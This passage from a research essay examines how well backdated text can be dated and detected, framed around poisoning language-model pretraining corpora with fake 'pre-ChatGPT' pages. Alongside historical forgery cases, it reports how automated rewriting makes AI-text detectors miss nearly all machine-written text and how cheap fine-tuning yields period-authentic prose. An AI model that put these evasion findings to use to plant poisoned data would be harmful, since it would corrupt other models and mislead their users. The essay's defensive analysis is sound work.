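A test based on verb tense did better. The researchers prompted each model with "In [year] there" and looked for the first year after which it was more likely to continue with "is" or "will" than with "was". The test's estimates were off by 0.85 years on average. It can only date a model, because a single document rarely contains enough sentences of this kind.

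### Inscriptions and manuscripts

Some of the best-known dating systems work on ancient sources. Ithaca restores and dates Greek inscriptions, and its successor Aeneas does the same for Latin. Google DeepMind (2025) trained Aeneas on more than 176,000 inscriptions. The system uses photographs to help identify where an inscription came from, but dates it from the text alone. It also retrieves inscriptions with similar wording or purpose, which a historian can inspect.

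*Contextualizing Ancient Texts with Generative Neural Networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2025) reports that its model's dates fall an average of 13 years from the correct range. That is impressive for a collection spanning some 1,500 years, but historians assigned the ranges treated as correct, so the distance from the true year could be larger.

A program trained on dates assigned by experts also learns the experts' habits. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026), a study of handwriting recognition for Greek papyri, says this of texts that editors had dated only to within a century. It also notes that a program using only the words dates the text's composition, not the physical copy. Such a program would date a first-century copy of Homer by Homer's language.

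*Dating ancient manuscripts using radiocarbon and AI-based writing style analysis* presents Enoch, a system that dates the Dead Sea Scrolls by combining radiocarbon dates with the shapes of the handwriting. It does not use the wording. Very few of the scrolls carry a date, so radiocarbon supplies the reference points. A web page has no parchment or handwriting to test, so Enoch's success is weak evidence of how well web text can be dated. Aeneas is a closer comparison.

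### Why a missing anachronism proves little

One genuine anachronism can show that a text is newer than its claimed date, however much period vocabulary it contains. A text that mentions Covid-19 can't have been written in 2011, even if every other sentence fits that year. A statistical program that adds up evidence from all the words can give this clue too little weight, so it makes sense to search for anachronisms separately.

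Someone still has to check whether the anachronism was in the original text or came from a scanning error, a modern preface or a later update. The rest of an updated page may be as old as its date suggests.

Language models are good at spotting anachronisms when the relevant dates are clear. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) tested whether GPT-4.1 could identify impossible events involving American presidents, where each event had a clear earliest possible date. Its accuracy ranged from 90.8% to 99.8%, depending on how many items it received at once and how many were impossible. Ordinary prose is harder because its details seldom have such clear dates, and the model must first notice that a detail is worth checking.

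As an invented example, suppose a search finds an anachronism in 60% of careless forgeries and 5% of careful ones, and never flags a genuine old text. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that a document is genuine rather than a careless forgery by 2.5 (1 ÷ 0.4), but the odds that it is genuine rather than a careful forgery by only 1.05 (1 ÷ 0.95). Even a careless forger has few chances to introduce an anachronism in a short article on a timeless subject.

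Period style is also weak evidence of a text's age. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report that when GPT-6 is told to write something from 1884, their dating program usually dates the result to within four years of that.

### Can any method tell 2021 from 2024?

Most of the benchmarks above use periods of decades or centuries, but a developer who wants text from before ChatGPT has to distinguish years that are very close together. The most useful evidence on this comes from a mistake in another field.

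Membership inference is the attempt to find out whether a model was trained on a particular text. To test their methods, researchers often took texts from before a model's cutoff as likely training data and texts from after it as unseen ones. Critics pointed out that a program could separate the two groups by date without using the model, so the tests had accidentally become benchmarks for text dating. Das and colleagues ran simple word and date searches on several of these benchmarks, and *SoK* (2024), a critical review, ran a word-counting classifier on an overlapping set of them.

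| Earlier and later texts | AUC | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia event pages: before 2017 and from 2023 | 0.99 | *SoK* |
| Wikipedia articles: before March 2020 and after August 2023 | 0.80 | Das and colleagues |
| Stack Exchange posts: before and after early 2023 | 0.61 | *SoK* |
| Abstracts of research papers: before and after early 2024 | 0.60 | *SoK* |

The near-perfect first result depends on dates in the text, which a forger can remove. The most useful words for the classifier included "2014", "2022" and "2023", because pages about events nearly always give dates. Abstracts rarely do, so for them the classifier had to rely on shifts in topic, such as more frequent use of "training" and "github".

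Das and colleagues also tried judging the age of each Wikipedia extract only by the latest date it mentions. This method identified 52.3% of the older extracts while misclassifying 5% of the newer ones as old. A new article about the distant past can pass as old under this test. Their word counter identified 94.7% of the older extracts at the same error rate.

The second row of the table is the closest match to telling 2021 text from 2024 text, with a gap of about three and a half years that includes ChatGPT's release. Its AUC of 0.80 is well above guessing, but it may partly reflect topic, because new Wikipedia articles are often about new people and events. The gap can also be too short for much to change. When Das and colleagues compared research papers from February and March 2023, their best method recognised 2.7% of the February papers while wrongly accepting 1% of the March ones. March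 papers were about 25 times as likely as February papers to contain either "GPT-4" or a file name linked to a conference deadline that month, but most papers contained neither.

*Leak It* (2026) repeated two of these tests. Word counts again separated the old and new Wikipedia extracts, with an AUC of 0.97. When both groups came from the same period, searching for dates gave an AUC of 0.56, close to guessing.

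A classifier may also detect when a text went online instead of when it was written. One test in *SoK* used two groups of books from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. Both groups were first published between 1850 and 1910, but the library released one later than the other. The classifier separated them almost perfectly, largely by the wording of the library's notices. With the first and last tenth of each book removed, the AUC was still 0.89. Such traces could expose a forger who pastes a 2011 article into a 2026 web template, if someone looks before the developer's software strips out the template.

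A program can often separate 2021 from 2024 when a text discusses current events or new technology. On other text, the results suggest it would do only slightly better than guessing. The classifiers tested were deliberately simple, and a modern language model could probably do better. But none of the tests included text written to look older. AI-text detectors may help distinguish these years, but only when the forgery is machine-written.

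### Screening a large corpus

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when forgeries are rare. If 1,000 of the 10 million documents in a corpus are forged, a detector that catches 90% of the forgeries and wrongly flags 1% of the honest documents will flag 900 forgeries and about 100,000 honest documents.

| | Forged | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 99,990 | 100,890 |
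| Not flagged | 100 | 9,899,010 | 9,899,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. At five minutes per flagged document, checking them all would take one person about 8,400 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. But a developer who only wants a clean corpus could delete every flagged document without checking them. This would remove 90% of the forgeries and 1% of the honest text, a loss many developers could accept. The deletions would do more harm if the false alarms were concentrated in one kind of writing, such as genuine old texts whose language was unusually modern for their date.

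The bigger problem is that the 90% figure is very optimistic for recent dates. If the scores for old and new texts follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.60 that wrongly flags 1% of honest documents would catch only about 2.5% of the forgeries. The developer would still delete 99,990 honest documents but would remove only about 25 forged ones, leaving the other 975 in the corpus.

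## Can a language model write text that passes as old?

A forger could ask a language model to write fake-vintage text. To pass as a book from 1890, the text has to avoid more than a century of changes in vocabulary, phrasing and attitudes. English has changed much less since 2019, so a fake blog post from that year mostly has to avoid sounding like AI.

### Imitating a book from before the First World War

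Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tried three ways of getting a model to write like books from 1905 to 1914. In the simplest, they prompted GPT-4o with a passage from such a book and its year of publication, and asked it to continue in the same style, with either one or twenty examples to learn from. They also fine-tuned a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, by training it further on about 2,000 passages from the period. Finally, they built GPT-1914, a much smaller model trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914.

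An automated judge, trained on American texts from 1810 to 2009, then estimated the date of each continuation. The researchers compared these estimates with those for genuine passages using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For GPT-4o the divergence was 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with twenty, and the judge most often dated its prose to the twenty-first century. The divergence was 0.006 for GPT-1914 and 0.002 for the fine-tuned model.

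The judge could only estimate dates, so it might have missed anachronisms that a person would notice. For a harder test, the researchers picked 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time. Alsace, for example, was then German, and writers often blamed beriberi on a fungus. The researchers wrote a question for each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on some of the questions and answers, and had it answer the rest. Three experts rated 80% of its answers as plausible for 1914, compared with 64% for ordinary GPT-4o and 48% for ordinary GPT-4o-mini. The experts found the answers difficult to rate and often had to look things up. They did not rate any genuine passages, so it is unclear how many of those they would have rejected.

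In a second test, new experts saw four unlabelled answers to the same question and had to pick the one from a real book. They chose correctly 56% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Otherwise, they picked the fine-tuned model's answer (30% of the time), GPT-4o's (10%) or GPT-4o-mini's (4%). Fine-tuning used about 200 passages and cost only $29.50. Someone checking a suspicious document would usually have a harder job than these experts, because they would have no genuine answer to the same question to compare it with.

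### The Chronologic benchmark

GPT-4o came out in 2024, and newer models are much better at this. In *Chronologic* (September 2026), Underwood and colleagues tested several of them on 866 questions drawn from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question specifies a setting, such as a religious magazine in New York in 1903. Some questions ask for a missing clause, a line of dialogue or a short passage that could have appeared there. Others test knowledge, including what people could not yet have known. One asks for the advantages of a type of radio antenna, as a 1924 handbook would have described them. The antenna did not exist until the 1940s, so the right answer is that there isn't enough information.

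The researchers trained two programs to judge style. One estimates when a passage was written and was trained on 66,000 passages from the 1700s to the 2020s. The other estimates whether a passage is genuine or AI-written and was trained on 29,000 genuine passages and imitations by a range of models. It classified 90% of passages correctly when the imitations came from models not used in its training.

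Both judges make mistakes on genuine prose too. If the first judge dates an answer meant for 1880 to 1907, that proves little unless it rarely does the same to real passages from 1880. The researchers therefore ranked each answer against genuine passages of similar length from within ten years of the target date, and recorded its percentile. If a model's answers were indistinguishable from real ones, their percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100. The score measures how far they are from that:

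Score = 100 × [1 − (W − W₀) / (0.5 − W₀)]

W is the distance between the model's percentiles, written as fractions from 0 to 1, and an even spread. W₀ is the average distance for equally large samples of genuine passages, whose percentiles are never perfectly evenly spread. A model scores 100 if W is no greater than W₀, and 0 if all its answers are at the same extreme.

| Model | Fit to date | Average date error, years | Authenticity | Content of written passages |
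|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.6 | 79.1 | 5.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 27.5 | 11.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 98.9 | 2.9 | 88.4 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.3 | 6.6 | 28.7 | 71.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.3 | 4.0 | 23.7 | 71.4 |
| talkie, chat version | 87.7 | 12.6 | 32.1 | 32.9 |

A Claude model produced the scores in the last column by comparing each passage with genuine answers and weaker alternatives. Genuine answers score 90 on average. The date errors are averages in which early and late misses cancel out, so GPT-6 Astra's 4.0 years does not mean the judge can date a single passage that closely. The judge is typically off by about 17 years on a single genuine passage.

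GPT-6 Astra's text matches the intended date almost perfectly but still sounds like AI to the second judge. Some signs are small. Where a medical textbook from 1888 has "the real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke", a modern model writes that the heart's contraction is the "primary driver" of blood flow. Both words existed in 1888, but the phrase was rare before 1960. Models also tend to exaggerate, using "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have used them and making female characters excessively pious.

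The result for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 is the most worrying for anyone hoping to catch forgeries this way. Training on just 340 examples raised its authenticity score from 11.9 to 88.4. Underwood and colleagues advise against giving that score much weight because it is so easy to improve. The same training made the model worse at other tasks, and its score for filling in missing text fell from 65.6 to 38.9.

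Newer models can also spot many of their own failures. When the researchers showed reasoning models their own poor answers beside genuine ones, the models picked the genuine answer 71% to 84% of the time. In an informal test, Claude Opus 5 recognised a sentence about sleeves, supposedly from an 1870s ladies' magazine, as AI-written, partly because it named no fabric or type of sleeve. This ability could help checkers find fakes, but it could also help forgers improve them. The date judge reads at most 256 tokens at a time, so a full-length article might be easier to identify as fake than these scores suggest.

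### Would a vintage model do better?

A vintage language model, which has read little or no modern text, is not necessarily much better at imitating old documents than a modern one. In *Chronologic*, the vintage model talkie scored barely higher than GPT-5.6 for authenticity and less than half as well for content. The authenticity judge may have scored talkie too low, since the judge's training material included imitations that talkie wrote. In a separate test of how much probability models gave to genuine period answers, talkie did best of the seven models tested. It seems to have learned the language of its sources well but to be unable to use it reliably on request.

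Talkie is also inconsistent about what year it is. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Benjamin Breen reports asking it the year 100 times. The median answer was around 1860, though its training data runs to 1930. In reply to another question, it named James Buchanan as the current president. Breen thinks the chat version sounds Victorian because it learned to converse from etiquette manuals and similar books, one of them from 1859. Still, he found its verse more authentic than GPT-5.5's.

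Training a vintage model to follow instructions can bring back modern habits. Levine and colleagues had a Claude model rate talkie's answers during this stage, and an earlier version of talkie ended up "speaking in listicles". Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this in TypewriterLM by limiting its example answers to words from a historical source passage and a short list of function words. The restriction did little harm to the answers. In head-to-head comparisons with GPT-1900, which had learned from a modern model's unrestricted answers, the two versions of TypewriterLM won 46.5% and 42.0% of the time. A forger could skip this training, but talkie without it scored only 12.6 for the content of its passages.

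Later material that got past the date filter can also show up in a model's writing. This may be information about later events, such as the New Deal in talkie's case, or traces of scanning. Luo and colleagues mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". A forger could delete an obvious phrase like that but might miss a subtler one.

The biggest drawback is probably subject matter, since a model whose training data stops in 1930 would be little help to a poisoner who wants to change what another model says about a current company or medicine. One of the yearly models with a 2019 cutoff would be more useful, and its training data should contain nothing about Covid-19, which would prevent some anachronisms. But the largest of the yearly models has only 4 billion parameters, according to Luo and colleagues, and a modern model with a careful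 editor would probably write a better blog post.

### Imitating a 2019 blog post

*Chronologic* stops at 1930, so its scores do not measure how well a model can imitate a recent year. That looks much easier, because simple dating programs could barely distinguish research abstracts written before and after early 2024, and a modern model already writes in roughly the English of 2019. The model still has to avoid sounding like AI and leave out later events and products, but a forger can check the text for those events and products.

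AI-text detectors are more useful here than programs that estimate when a text was written. Almost nobody could have generated a fluent article by computer in 2011, so if a page with that date is AI-written, either the date is false or somebody has changed the text since. Some detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because AI text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Others compare the predictions of several models, or learn the difference from labelled examples.

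The best commercial detectors now raise very few false alarms on genuine older text. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran two of them on essays that applicants to an American master's programme submitted from 2020 to 2022. GPTZero confidently labelled 0.1% to 0.3% of each year's essays as AI-written, and Pangram labelled at most 0.1%. The rates rise to 1.0% to 1.6% for GPTZero and 1.4% to 2.8% for Pangram when essays labelled "mixed" are included, along with GPTZero labels at any confidence level.

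Two smaller tests found no false alarms from either detector. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 assorted human texts from before 2022. With samples this small, the true false-alarm rate could still be around 1%.

Other detectors are far worse. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts written by non-native English speakers from 2018 to 2022. A detector called Binoculars flagged almost none of them as AI-written, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and a simple method based on word predictability flagged every one. After professional editing by humans, the share flagged rose to 32% for Fast-DetectGPT but fell from 17% to 8% for another detector, MAGE.

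Older tests also found a bias against non-native writers. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes one in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. Isley and colleagues looked for a similar bias in GPTZero and found no sign of it, so the problem may be smaller with current commercial tools.

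### What detectors miss

Detectors also do well on unaltered AI text. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Pangram and GPTZero caught all 200 examples from three recent models. Karr and colleagues found that detectors do worse on altered text. They had Gemini 3 Flash produce three new versions of each abstract, then ran all of them through a commercial tool that rewrites AI text to sound human. The table gives the share of AI versions that each detector missed for the papers from 2013 to 2015.

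| Text | Missed by Pangram | Missed by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| New abstract written from the article | 2.6% | 15.7% |
| Original abstract revised, with the article as context | 19.9% | 54.6% |
| Original abstract revised on its own | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| All three versions after automated rewriting | 98.5% | 96.0% |

Rewriting made both detectors almost useless. But Karr and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their meaning, and a poisoner needs the false claim to survive. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), an earlier study, found a weaker effect. Three detectors still caught 71%, 58% and 52% of text by the model DeepSeek after a paraphrasing tool had reworded it to sound human. That study had only 49 samples and used different tools, so the two results are hard to compare.

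Pangram flagged 64% of the human-written abstracts that Gemini had only revised. A detector might therefore flag an honest website's article that a person wrote in 2014 if the owner had asked an AI to tidy it up last year.

The screening example used earlier had a corpus of 10 million documents, 1,000 of them forged. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of honest documents and misses 2.6% of forgeries, as Pangram did with newly written abstracts, would flag 974 forgeries and about 10,000 honest documents. If the forger had used automated rewriting and the miss rate rose to 98.5%, the detector would still flag about 10,000 honest documents but only 15 forgeries.

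Human readers are unlikely to detect AI-written text reliably. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. The officers' AUC was 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating.

AI-text detectors are also not built to catch forgeries written by people, such as the gardening-club article. *Who Wrote This?* distinguishes between deciding whether a text looks machine-like, working out how somebody produced it, and certifying that a particular person wrote it under particular conditions. Detectors do only the first. Human forgers would struggle to fake a document from 1890 because, as Underwood and colleagues point out, living people cannot reliably write in the language of a vanished era. But anyone who kept a blog in 2019 can still write in the style they used then.

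## How have forged old documents been planted and exposed?

Besides getting the language right, a forger has to persuade people that the document is old. The usual way is to plant it somewhere they already trust, such as a library, an archive or the evidence in a lawsuit.

### First editions that never existed

Thomas J. Wise was among the most respected book collectors in England. He was president of the Bibliographical Society from 1922 to 1924, according to the archive catalogue AIM25. From the late 1880s, he and a fellow collector, Harry Buxton Forman, had a London firm print small pamphlets of works by famous Victorian writers, with false early dates on the title pages. Most of the poems and essays were genuine. The false dates made the pamphlets valuable because collectors pay far more for a first edition than for a reprint.

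The best-known pamphlet contains Elizabeth Barrett Browning's *Sonnets from the Portuguese*. Its title page is dated Reading, 1847, but the sonnets first appeared in 1850. No 1847 edition existed, so nobody could compare the pamphlet with a genuine copy. In 1894 the critic Edmund Gosse supplied a story that the poet had the sonnets printed privately for her friends. The blogger ersby (2013) names three authorities who vouched for the pamphlet's origins, Gosse and the two forgers, Forman and Wise. Wise also got copies of his pamphlets into the British Museum's library and listed them in the bibliographies he compiled, so a buyer who looked one up would find it in both.

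In 1934 the booksellers John Carter and Graham Pollard published *An Enquiry into the Nature of Certain Nineteenth Century Pamphlets*. According to Edwards in *Tinker Tailor Forger Spy*, they showed that nearly fifty supposed first editions were either forgeries or highly suspect. One was a pamphlet of sonnets dated 1847, but its paper contained chemically treated wood pulp, which British papermakers did not use until the 1870s. Its type was also too modern. In older type, the top of the f and the tail of the j stuck out beyond the metal block and often broke off. Typefounders later redesigned the letters to fit, and the pamphlet used the redesigned versions.

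The same type, with a question mark from a different set, appeared in a reprint that Wise had openly ordered from the printers Richard Clay and Sons. This led Carter and Pollard to the firm and then to Wise. They did not call him the forger in print, but few readers can have missed that they meant him.

Some of the evidence came from the historical record and the wording of the texts, rather than from paper or type. No known copy of the sonnets had an inscription from the poet, and no letter or diary from the 1840s mentioned the edition. About thirty years earlier, the editors of John Ruskin's collected works had noticed that a supposedly early Ruskin pamphlet followed wording he had adopted only in a later edition. Comparing the two texts was enough to discover this, without examining the physical pamphlet.

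### What paper and ink can prove

Carter and Pollard tested the paper to establish the earliest date it could have been made. European papermakers used mainly linen and cotton rags until the nineteenth century, then added esparto grass and wood pulp. Examiners can distinguish these fibres with a microscope and a chemical stain.

Ink can reveal a false date. Ballpoint pens went on general sale in the 1940s, so a ballpoint signature on a letter dated 1920 is false. Chemists can also measure the solvents in ballpoint ink, which evaporate over the first few years. A large amount left in a supposedly thirty-year-old signature suggests that someone wrote it recently, although the rate of evaporation depends on storage conditions.

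Radiocarbon dating can identify material from after about 1955. The nuclear tests that contaminated steel also nearly doubled the amount of carbon-14 in the northern atmosphere by the mid-1960s. Plants absorb carbon-14 from the air, so paper made from plants that grew in those decades contains more of it than any older paper. A genuine letter from 1940 should not have this excess. The marker is now fading, as burning coal and oil releases carbon with almost no carbon-14. By the early 2020s, the level in the air had fallen roughly to what it was before the tests.

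These tests can show that a document is newer than its stated date, but they can't show that the writing is old, because a forger can write on blank pages cut from an old book. The fibres and carbon will then give the correct date for the paper.

### Planting records in an archive

John Drewe planted false records in art archives to make forged paintings look genuine. Between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s, he sold about 200 fake modern paintings, all made by the artist John Myatt. A laboratory could easily have exposed many of them, because Myatt used household emulsion mixed with lubricating jelly. But buyers of modern art rely heavily on provenance, the history of who has owned and exhibited a work, and Drewe invented one for each painting. He won the Tate Gallery's confidence, partly with a £20,000 donation, and gained access to its archive as a researcher. There and in other London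 art archives, he slipped photographs of the fakes and doctored catalogue pages among genuine records. Dealers who checked a painting's history in these archives would find the one Drewe had invented.

Mary Lisa Palmer of the Giacometti Association thought a supposed Giacometti looked wrong and kept investigating despite the paperwork. Drewe's former partner also gave the police incriminating papers he had left behind. A jury convicted him in 1999, but the police recovered fewer than half of the paintings. The archives still had to find every record he had altered.

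A few years later, someone did much the same at the National Archives in London, which holds the British government's historical records. Three books by Martin Allen, published between 2000 and 2005, made startling claims about the Second World War, including that British agents had murdered the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler on Churchill's orders. The books cited letters and memos in the archive's files. The forgeries seemed credible because everything else in the files was genuine and a footnote to a forged letter looks like any other.

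The National Archives' *Investigation into Forged Documents discovered amongst Authentic Public Records* describes how the forgeries were discovered. In October 2004 a prominent historian of the war wrote to question some of the papers. The archive examined them in a limited way and reached no firm conclusion. In June 2005 Ben Fenton, a journalist at the Daily Telegraph, raised doubts about papers cited in the Himmler book, and his newspaper paid a private laboratory to test five of them. All five were forgeries. The archive then checked the other papers cited in Allen's books and found 24 more forgeries.

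Some of the mistakes were basic. Dawn reported that letters supposedly sent by a wartime minister in 1945 had laser-printed letterheads. Fenton's *Martin Allen* says that all 29 documents were typed on just four typewriters. The Irish Times' *Integrity of archives* adds that some signatures were forged and some names and titles were wrong. A historian could have caught the wrong names and titles from a typed transcript.

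The archive is inconsistent about how many papers were tested in a laboratory. It states in one place that all 29 were, but elsewhere it lists six untested papers that staff judged false because their formatting, dating and style resembled those of the proven forgeries. News reports counted 12 affected files, while the catalogue lists 14.

Nobody has been convicted of planting the papers. The Irish Times' *Writer based books on forged national archive files* reports that police interviewed Allen, who was believed to be the only reader to have taken out all the affected files. Allen denied involvement and said, "I think I have been set up", according to the Taipei Times' *Himmler assassination documents faked* (2005). Prosecutors decided in 2006 not to bring a case. The archive moved the forgeries to a separate series with a label explaining what they are, but it could not correct copies of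 the three books, which still present the claims as history.

### Backdated files in COPA v Wright

The most detailed public examination of backdated computer files comes from a dispute about Bitcoin. In October 2008, someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the white paper that first described Bitcoin. Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, later claimed to be Nakamoto. An industry group, the Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), asked the High Court in London to declare that he was not. Wright produced what he said were notes and drafts from before the white paper came out.

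In *Crypto Open Patent Alliance v Craig Steven Wright* (2024), Mr Justice Mellor ruled that Wright was not Nakamoto and had "lied to the Court extensively and repeatedly". An appendix, the High Court's *Findings Regarding COPA's Pleaded Forgery Allegations* (2024), covers about forty allegations of forgery. The judge found them all proved and held Wright responsible for every one. Much of the evidence came from COPA's forensic examiner, Mr Madden, and Wright's own experts agreed with most of Madden's findings.

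A word-processor file's metadata can record which program made the file, which fonts it uses, how long somebody spent editing it and what other software has been used on it. A forger who changes the visible date can easily overlook these details.

| Document | Claimed date | Trace in the file | Date of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal for a law dissertation | 2007 | Timestamp from Grammarly, a writing assistant | August 2019 |
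| "Project BlackNet" research paper | October 2002 | Made with Microsoft Word 2013 | February 2014 |
| "A Competing Transaction or Block Model" | June 2007 | Version number of Microsoft Word | Released September 2007 |
| Article on computer security | June 2006 | Template from Pandoc, a file converter | 2022 |

The dissertation proposal also referred to two fonts, Calibri Light and Nirmala UI. Their designers gave evidence that they had not yet conceived of either font in 2007. The file's recorded editing time was 131 days, 21 hours and 50 minutes, which suggested that somebody had changed the computer's clock between opening the file and saving it.

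Wright said that such traces appeared because employees had opened the old documents on a shared network years later, and their software had inserted the new details automatically. Software can add recent traces to an old text, but Madden's evidence was that these traces required somebody to work on the document, which would also have updated its "last modified" date from 2007. The Grammarly timestamps also varied from document to document, which a single automatic update would not explain. The timestamp in the dissertation proposal was from about two hours before Wright posted a copy online to support his claim.

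### A false time capsule

COPA served Madden's first report on 1 September 2023. Wright then announced that he had found better evidence, including a copy of a hard drive from 31 October 2007 that he said nobody had edited since. The High Court appendix describes what the experts found on it.

The copy did come from a real computer, which its user last shut down in July 2007. It held more than 165,000 original files. Somebody added documents to it from 17 to 19 September 2023, with the clock set back to October 2007. Windows labels files with an identifier for the user account that created them. The original files had one identifier, but 71 of the documents Wright wanted to rely on, including every one that supported his claim, had another. The copy also contained a type of log that Windows XP, its supposed operating system, did not keep, and the log recorded edits in September 2023.

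Madden also recovered deleted versions of the drive, which contained earlier drafts of the forgeries. One document had cited a paper from 2016, and in the later version a question mark replaced the year. Another had referred to "the original Bitcoin White Paper", which the forger changed to "the proposed Timecoin system". The forger was finding and removing anachronisms in his own text, and without the deleted copies nobody could have known about these two.

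The judge rejected Wright's claim that hackers had tampered with the drive and found that Wright had planted the documents himself. Mixing a few false papers with many genuine ones had worked for a time at the National Archives. In Wright's case, the genuine files made the false ones easier to find, because the experts could see what a normal file on that computer looked like.

### Switching to plain text

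All but one of the new documents were in formats that keep little or no metadata. Many were in LaTeX, a typesetting system in which the author writes plain text with formatting commands. In the judge's view, Madden's report had "taught him the pitfalls of documents containing metadata".

Wright presented some of the LaTeX files as the source of the white paper, but both sides' experts agreed that Nakamoto had written it in OpenOffice 2.4. The files also loaded 14 software packages that nobody could have used in 2009. Package names are part of a LaTeX file's text, so they can expose a forgery even if the forger avoids metadata.

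Overleaf, the website where Wright kept the files, had also recorded his edits in a log he could not alter. The main file began as a blank document on 19 November 2023, and he changed it at least 211 times by 1 December. On 17 November, he had spent over half an hour adjusting the word spacing in one line of an earlier version to match the published paper. COPA's allies in the case turned the log into an animation, and the judge agreed that it showed part of the forgery in real time.

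One of Wright's exhibits was a set of handwritten minutes of a meeting dated August 2007. COPA traced the notepad to a Chinese manufacturer whose first print proof dated from November 2009. On the last day of the trial, Wright's lawyers produced an archived web page that showed the pad on sale in July 2009. This cast some doubt on the manufacturer's dates but did not show that the pad existed in 2007. The judge assumed in Wright's favour that the pad might have been available earlier, and he conceded that it might have been unsafe to call this document a forgery on its own. He still found it to be forged, because of Wright's other forgeries and because the contents were suspicious. The minutes set October 2008 as the deadline for a document, more than a year ahead, and the white paper came out on the last day of that month.

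Wright applied for permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the application as totally without merit, the Law Gazette reports.

### What is left in plain text

Most of this evidence would be missing from a pretraining corpus. When a developer's software reduces a web page to its main text, it discards fonts, file properties and edit histories. A scanned letter loses its letterhead and typewriter marks when it is converted to text. Common Crawl stores each page's code, which an investigator could check for clues. But a forger who publishes on his own website never has to hand over the file or computer he used to write the article.

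Some of the clues in the Wright case survive in plain text. He dated one paper to late 2008, before Bitcoin's release, but it mentioned "UTXO", an abbreviation for a payment that nobody has yet spent. Mellor traced the term to a chat message of 21 June 2012, in which a developer said he would start using it. The paper also mentioned CheckBlockHeader, a piece of code that another developer added in 2014, and "Bitcoin Core", a name that dates from the same year. Wright replied that he had used these terms privately. None of the roughly one thousand available emails and posts by Nakamoto contains "UTXO".

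Searching a document's wording can find anachronisms like these, with the same limits as any dating by language. This was easier for Bitcoin than it would be for most subjects, because its developers had left a dated record of almost everything they wrote and could say who had invented a term and when.

Comparing texts can expose a forgery even when every word fits the period. Wright had posted an abstract that he appeared to date to 2001 and that closely resembled the white paper's. The resemblance alone did not show who had copied whom, but Wright's version included corrections that Nakamoto had made between circulating a draft in August 2008 and publishing the paper in October. A text written before the white paper would be unlikely to match the final wording where the draft did not. The editors of Ruskin had used the same reasoning. A developer could search automatically for pages with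 old claimed dates that share long passages with newer text, but would need an intermediate version to tell which came first.

A forged document can also contradict itself. Wright's "Project BlackNet" paper was an old plan for a computer security project with passages about digital cash added. The new passages described a fourth stage, but the budget still ended at the third, labelled the final phase. A version that Wright sent to the Australian government in 2003 had no fourth stage. This kind of mistake comes from altering a genuine document, so someone who writes a short article from scratch is less likely to make it.

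The last kind of evidence is custody history, the record of where a document has been and who has had access to it. Wright's new files had not appeared in a dozen earlier rounds of disclosure, and they turned up just after an expert had discredited the old ones. At the National Archives, the police could start from the record of who had ordered each file. For a web page, the nearest equivalents are its address, its capture date and the history of the website. A corpus can store the address and capture date in very little space, but somebody has to decide to keep them.

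Custody evidence can also be forged. Drewe made false records for his paintings and planted them where an honest buyer would look. A forger might similarly add a false entry to an online repository to support a forged book.

The judge's reasoning about the handwritten minutes may be more useful to a developer than any single test. He allowed the proven forgeries to count against a doubtful document from the same person. A developer who finds one backdated page on a website could distrust every other page there without proving each one false. This would be unfair to some honest websites that an attacker had broken into, but losing a few of them would do little harm to a corpus.

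The main obstacle to more thorough checking is the time and money it takes. The court needed expert witnesses and a 150-page appendix to address about forty allegations. It could also order Wright to produce evidence, although he resisted, and it had a genuine white paper for comparison. Nobody could examine every document in a corpus of hundreds of millions this closely.

### Forgeries that nobody found

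These cases are very weak evidence of how often forgery succeeds, because they are all failures. Suppose checkers at an archive find 29 forgeries. The total would be about 58 if they catch half of all forgeries and about 2,900 if they catch one in a hundred, and the 29 cases don't show which rate is closer to the true one.

Both investigations were limited in scope. The National Archives found its forgeries by checking papers that Allen's books had cited, so its search would not have covered a planted paper that no author had used. The archive's catalogue now has more than 27 million records. In the Wright case, the judge limited the number of forgeries that COPA could pursue, to keep the trial manageable. He made a general finding that the remaining challenged documents were also not authentic, but the trial did not examine them in the same detail.

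Exposed forgeries are also unusual because they tend to support valuable or sensational claims, which give somebody a reason to pay for an investigation. A newspaper paid for the first tests on the Himmler papers, and a well-funded opponent pursued Wright. Even with that kind of interest, Wise's pamphlets fooled most collectors for about forty years. A dull article with one wrong instruction, planted to poison training data, might never attract an investigator. Its author needs only a crawler to collect the page and doesn't have to convince a buyer or a judge.

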